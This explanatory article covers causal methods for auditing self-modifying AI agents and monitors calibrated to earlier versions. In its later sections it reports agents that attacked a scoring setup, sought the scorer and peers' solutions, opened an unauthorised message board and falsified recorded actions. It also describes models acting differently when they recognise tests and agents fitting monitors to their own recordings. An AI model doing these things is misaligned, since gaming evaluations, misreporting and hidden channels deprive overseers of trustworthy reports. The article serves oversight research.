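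Restoring an agent also doesn't remove what it has written elsewhere. One agent in the evaluation lost part of its history in a reset, then found its earlier messages and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. If the auditor can't find reliable boundaries between groups, switching the whole system on and off avoids comparing agents that influence each other at the same moment, but it reintroduces carryover.

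### Outputs that become data

An action aₜ affects the agent's next state and, in live use, can also affect its next input, uₜ₊₁. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to study how this and similar problems could arise when an AI developer uses coding agents internally.

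Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a relatively slow process in which code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate in the codebase. The agent consults that codebase for its next task, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal. If the agent consistently overlooks one kind of error, the tests it writes may overlook it too.

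A standard that shifts as the code changes can hide a decline in quality. For example, reviewers who examine the most unusual 5 percent of changes will always examine 5 percent, however far the code has drifted. The auditor can look for drift with a fixed set of tests that people wrote before the agent started work. Labelling each file with who or what wrote it also helps the auditor see how much of what the agent reads is its own earlier output.

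The operator can measure how the agent's own changes affect its results by giving a random share of tasks, perhaps 5 percent, to a frozen earlier version. If the present agent's results fall while the frozen version's stay level, the agent has probably got worse. If both fall, the codebase may have become harder to work in. Because both versions read the same codebase, comparing them misses any harm that the feedback does to both. Measuring the whole effect would require running two separate copies of the project, one with the feedback and one without, for long enough to diverge.

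### A model that changes underneath

Saving an agent's instructions and memory doesn't freeze the agent if it calls a hosted model, because the provider may replace the model behind the same name, change its hidden instructions or alter how it samples words. If this happens in the same week that the agent adopts an edit, comparing that week with the previous one attributes the effects of the provider's change to the edit.

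Sending the model the same set of requests several times a day, with no memory attached, will often reveal a change in the model. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies three other things to watch in a running agent: its memory and retrieved text, the versions and formats of its tools, and the work it receives.

Where the provider allows it, the operator can request a fixed model version. Otherwise the auditor should run the old and new agents at the same time, so that a change of model reaches both. Suppose the agent's skip rate rises from 10 to 25 percent after an edit, while a copy without the edit, calling the same hosted model, goes from 10 to 18 percent. The estimated effect of the edit is

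(25 − 10) − (18 − 10) = 7 points

This calculation assumes that the new model would have raised both agents' skip rates by the same amount. It may not have, since the new model might follow the edited instruction more closely than the old one did. In that case, the 7 points measure the edit's effect under only one of the models.

### Actions missing from the logs

Sometimes the auditor wants to predict how a new version would do before letting it touch real mail. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the old version's logs. Let s be the recorded situation, including the agent's state, a the action it took, and r the outcome. Over n logged decisions, the estimated average outcome under the new policy is

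(1/n) × Σ [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × r

The fraction is a weight. It counts an action more heavily if the new policy takes it more often than the old one did. Suppose the old agent made 1,000 deletions, and r is 1 if the owner complained and 0 otherwise:

| Action | Logged deletions | Complaints | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 900 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
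| Skips asking | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The old agent drew complaints about 1.9 percent of its deletions. The estimate for the new one is (9 × 0.67 + 10 × 4) / 1,000, or 4.6 percent. Ten complaints with large weights account for most of that figure. Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 deletions give an estimate only about as precise as 500 equally weighted ones would.

The weights multiply over a session. Ten skips in a row would have a weight of 4¹⁰, over a million, so one rare session could determine the whole estimate. The method is therefore better suited to single decisions than to long sequences of them. It also requires the old policy's probabilities for each decision, and a self-modifying agent may have had a different policy every day. If the operator didn't save those probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by restoring the agent's state from each day and sampling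 its decisions repeatedly.

Weighting cannot estimate the effect of an action that the old agent never took. If the agent always asked before deleting contracts, π_old is zero for skipping the question, and the logs contain no outcomes of skipping it. The auditor can check for this by counting each action separately for each kind of mail, since an overall skip rate of 10 percent may come entirely from newsletters.

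The operator can fill some gaps in the evidence by having the agent choose at random whether to delete an email in a small share of harmless cases, such as newsletters that go to a recoverable bin. Randomly deleting contracts would be unacceptable, so the auditor has to test those deletions in a duplicate mailbox, which leaves some doubt about how the real owner would have reacted.

### Events that nobody recorded

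Self-modifying systems rarely make edits at random times. Suppose the owner loses a contract and complains, and the agent adopts a rule about asking first. The owner also becomes more careful and stops writing "just clear this out". The skip rate falls by 15 points, but an auditor can't tell how much of the drop the rule caused, because the owner's new caution began on the same day and the logs don't record how hurried the owner was.

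The auditor can look for such an event by checking something the edit shouldn't affect, such as how often the owner corrects the agent's calendar entries. If those corrections also fall sharply that week, the owner's behaviour has probably changed. A random delay between accepting an edit and switching it on lets the auditor separate the edit's effect from that of the change in the owner's behaviour. Across many edits, the auditor can compare cases the same number of days after the triggering event, some with the edit active and others still waiting for it.

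For past edits, a sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version, the bias from hurried requests is

bias = effect of hurry on the skip rate × change in the share of hurried requests

If the agent skips 30 percentage points more often when a request is hurried, the share of hurried requests would have to fall by 50 points to explain the whole 15-point drop. If it fell by 20 points, the bias would be 6 points, and the rule would account for the other 9. An E-value applies similar reasoning to a risk ratio. Neither calculation shows whether the unrecorded influence exists, so the auditor still has to judge how large a change in the owner's habits is plausible.

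### When the audit changes the agent

An audit can change the agent being audited. If the auditor sends fifty test requests about invoices through the working agent, the agent may save a note that its owner cares about invoices, and then handle the next real invoice differently. Running the tests on copies of the agent prevents this, provided the auditor also discards anything the copies write to shared memory. If a hosted product doesn't allow this, the auditor can leave some comparable accounts untested and check afterwards whether their agents behave differently from the tested ones.

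Copies avoid that problem but not the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose both versions of the mail agent always ask for approval when they recognise one:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | 10% of runs | 60% of runs |
| Skip rate when it doesn't | 20% | 40% |
| Skip rate in the test | 0.9 × 20 = 18% | 0.4 × 40 = 16% |

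The new version would skip approval twice as often in ordinary use, but it looks slightly safer in the test. Restoring the agent's files perfectly would not correct this, because the agent could still tell from its surroundings that it was being tested.

In the July evaluation, METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score them, or in gaining access to it. This shows that thinking about the scorer was common among these agents, so a frozen copy of such an agent may respond to its idea of the test as well as to the task. It doesn't show how often a model would recognise a disguised test, since the agents had instructions about which solutions would count. METR also lacked time to check the classifications carefully.

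The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the grader made no such check. An auditor therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour from the real scoring rule alone. The auditor could vary what the copies are told about scoring while leaving the task unchanged. Another option is to compare unchanged branches with the recorded sessions they start from, although a difference could also come from an error in the reconstruction.

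### Monitors set for an earlier version

A monitor watches a running agent and raises an alarm when the agent's behaviour looks wrong. Many monitors compare the behaviour with a baseline, the range in which an earlier version usually stayed. Suppose the old mail agent read 5 to 15 messages before each deletion, and the alarm goes off above 20. The alarm will go off constantly for a more careful version that reads 25, but never for a careless one that reads two.

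Carlucci and colleagues list this mismatch between safeguards and the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use as a system-level hazard. They would require safeguards to match or exceed those capabilities at all times. Help Net Security explains that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor keeps comparing it with the old one until somebody updates the rules. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis shows how the failure can happen, but not how often. It concerns a generic company reconstructed from public documents, and they describe their findings as illustrative.

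In two experiments, *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated 17 agents and made seven of them drift. With a poorly calibrated baseline, three sound agents exceeded their alarm thresholds, and one drifting agent received only a mild warning because its threshold was 0.126 instead of about 0.052. A better-matched baseline classified all 17 correctly. Real drift would be harder to recognise than drift the researchers had added themselves.

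In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), coding agents wrote monitors for programs they had made to play the video game Seaquest. In one condition, every monitor raised no alarm in its agent's last test, which typically covered six recorded episodes, but then raised an alarm on at least 90 percent of new episodes in which nothing had changed. A monitor with that false alarm rate would raise no alarm on six new episodes about once in a million tries, so the agents had presumably fitted the monitors to their own recordings. An operator who resets a baseline after an edit should therefore test it on fresh runs of the new version.

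Resetting the baseline after every edit can also hide a gradual change. If the alarm allows a rise of 3 points in the skip rate, ten edits that each add 2 points will raise the rate by 20 points without setting off the alarm. The operator can avoid this by keeping a second baseline from the version that people last examined and approved. For compliance, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly recommends taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, and reassessing the agent whenever its behaviour drifts too far from the baseline used in its original assessment. An operator who checks either baseline every day also needs an anytime-valid test.

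### Inferring reasons after an incident

When something has already gone wrong, records may be all an auditor has. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, as well as the shared messages. They estimated that these covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. But in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions or results. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

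The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning alone would be weak evidence for this, because stated reasons need not drive decisions. Their behaviour is better evidence, because many already had an answer they could have submitted, yet kept working for days. That makes sense if they believed the answer wouldn't count without an acceptable explanation of how they had found it. Other motives could have contributed, and the record often fits several, much as different internal explanations can fit the same model. The classification also found that 89 of the 100 agents wanted task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved, did most of the reading.

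It is harder to establish what made the agents behave this way. METR argues that impossible tasks drove them to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. This is a strong association, but agents stuck on unsolved tasks may also have worked for longer and so had more time to find the board. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. It bases this on a retrospective review of training records, which can suggest such a cause but can't show what would have happened without that training.

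In early July, before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage, which erased an earlier set of messages. Within days, newly started agents had created another message board. The rebuild was an accidental intervention, and it showed that the agents didn't need the old messages to start communicating, although their training could still have taught them to look for such a channel.

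METR reports no reruns of the agents under changed conditions. Its investigators couldn't query the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to its weights. With access, they could have restarted agents in a sealed environment and given some of them solvable tasks and others impossible ones, with the same amount of time for both groups. They could also have told half of the agents that only the answer would count. If those agents had submitted their answers and stopped, the explanation based on the scorer would have much stronger support. Tracing the behaviour to its origin would also require retraining. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that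 a full investigation could take weeks or months.
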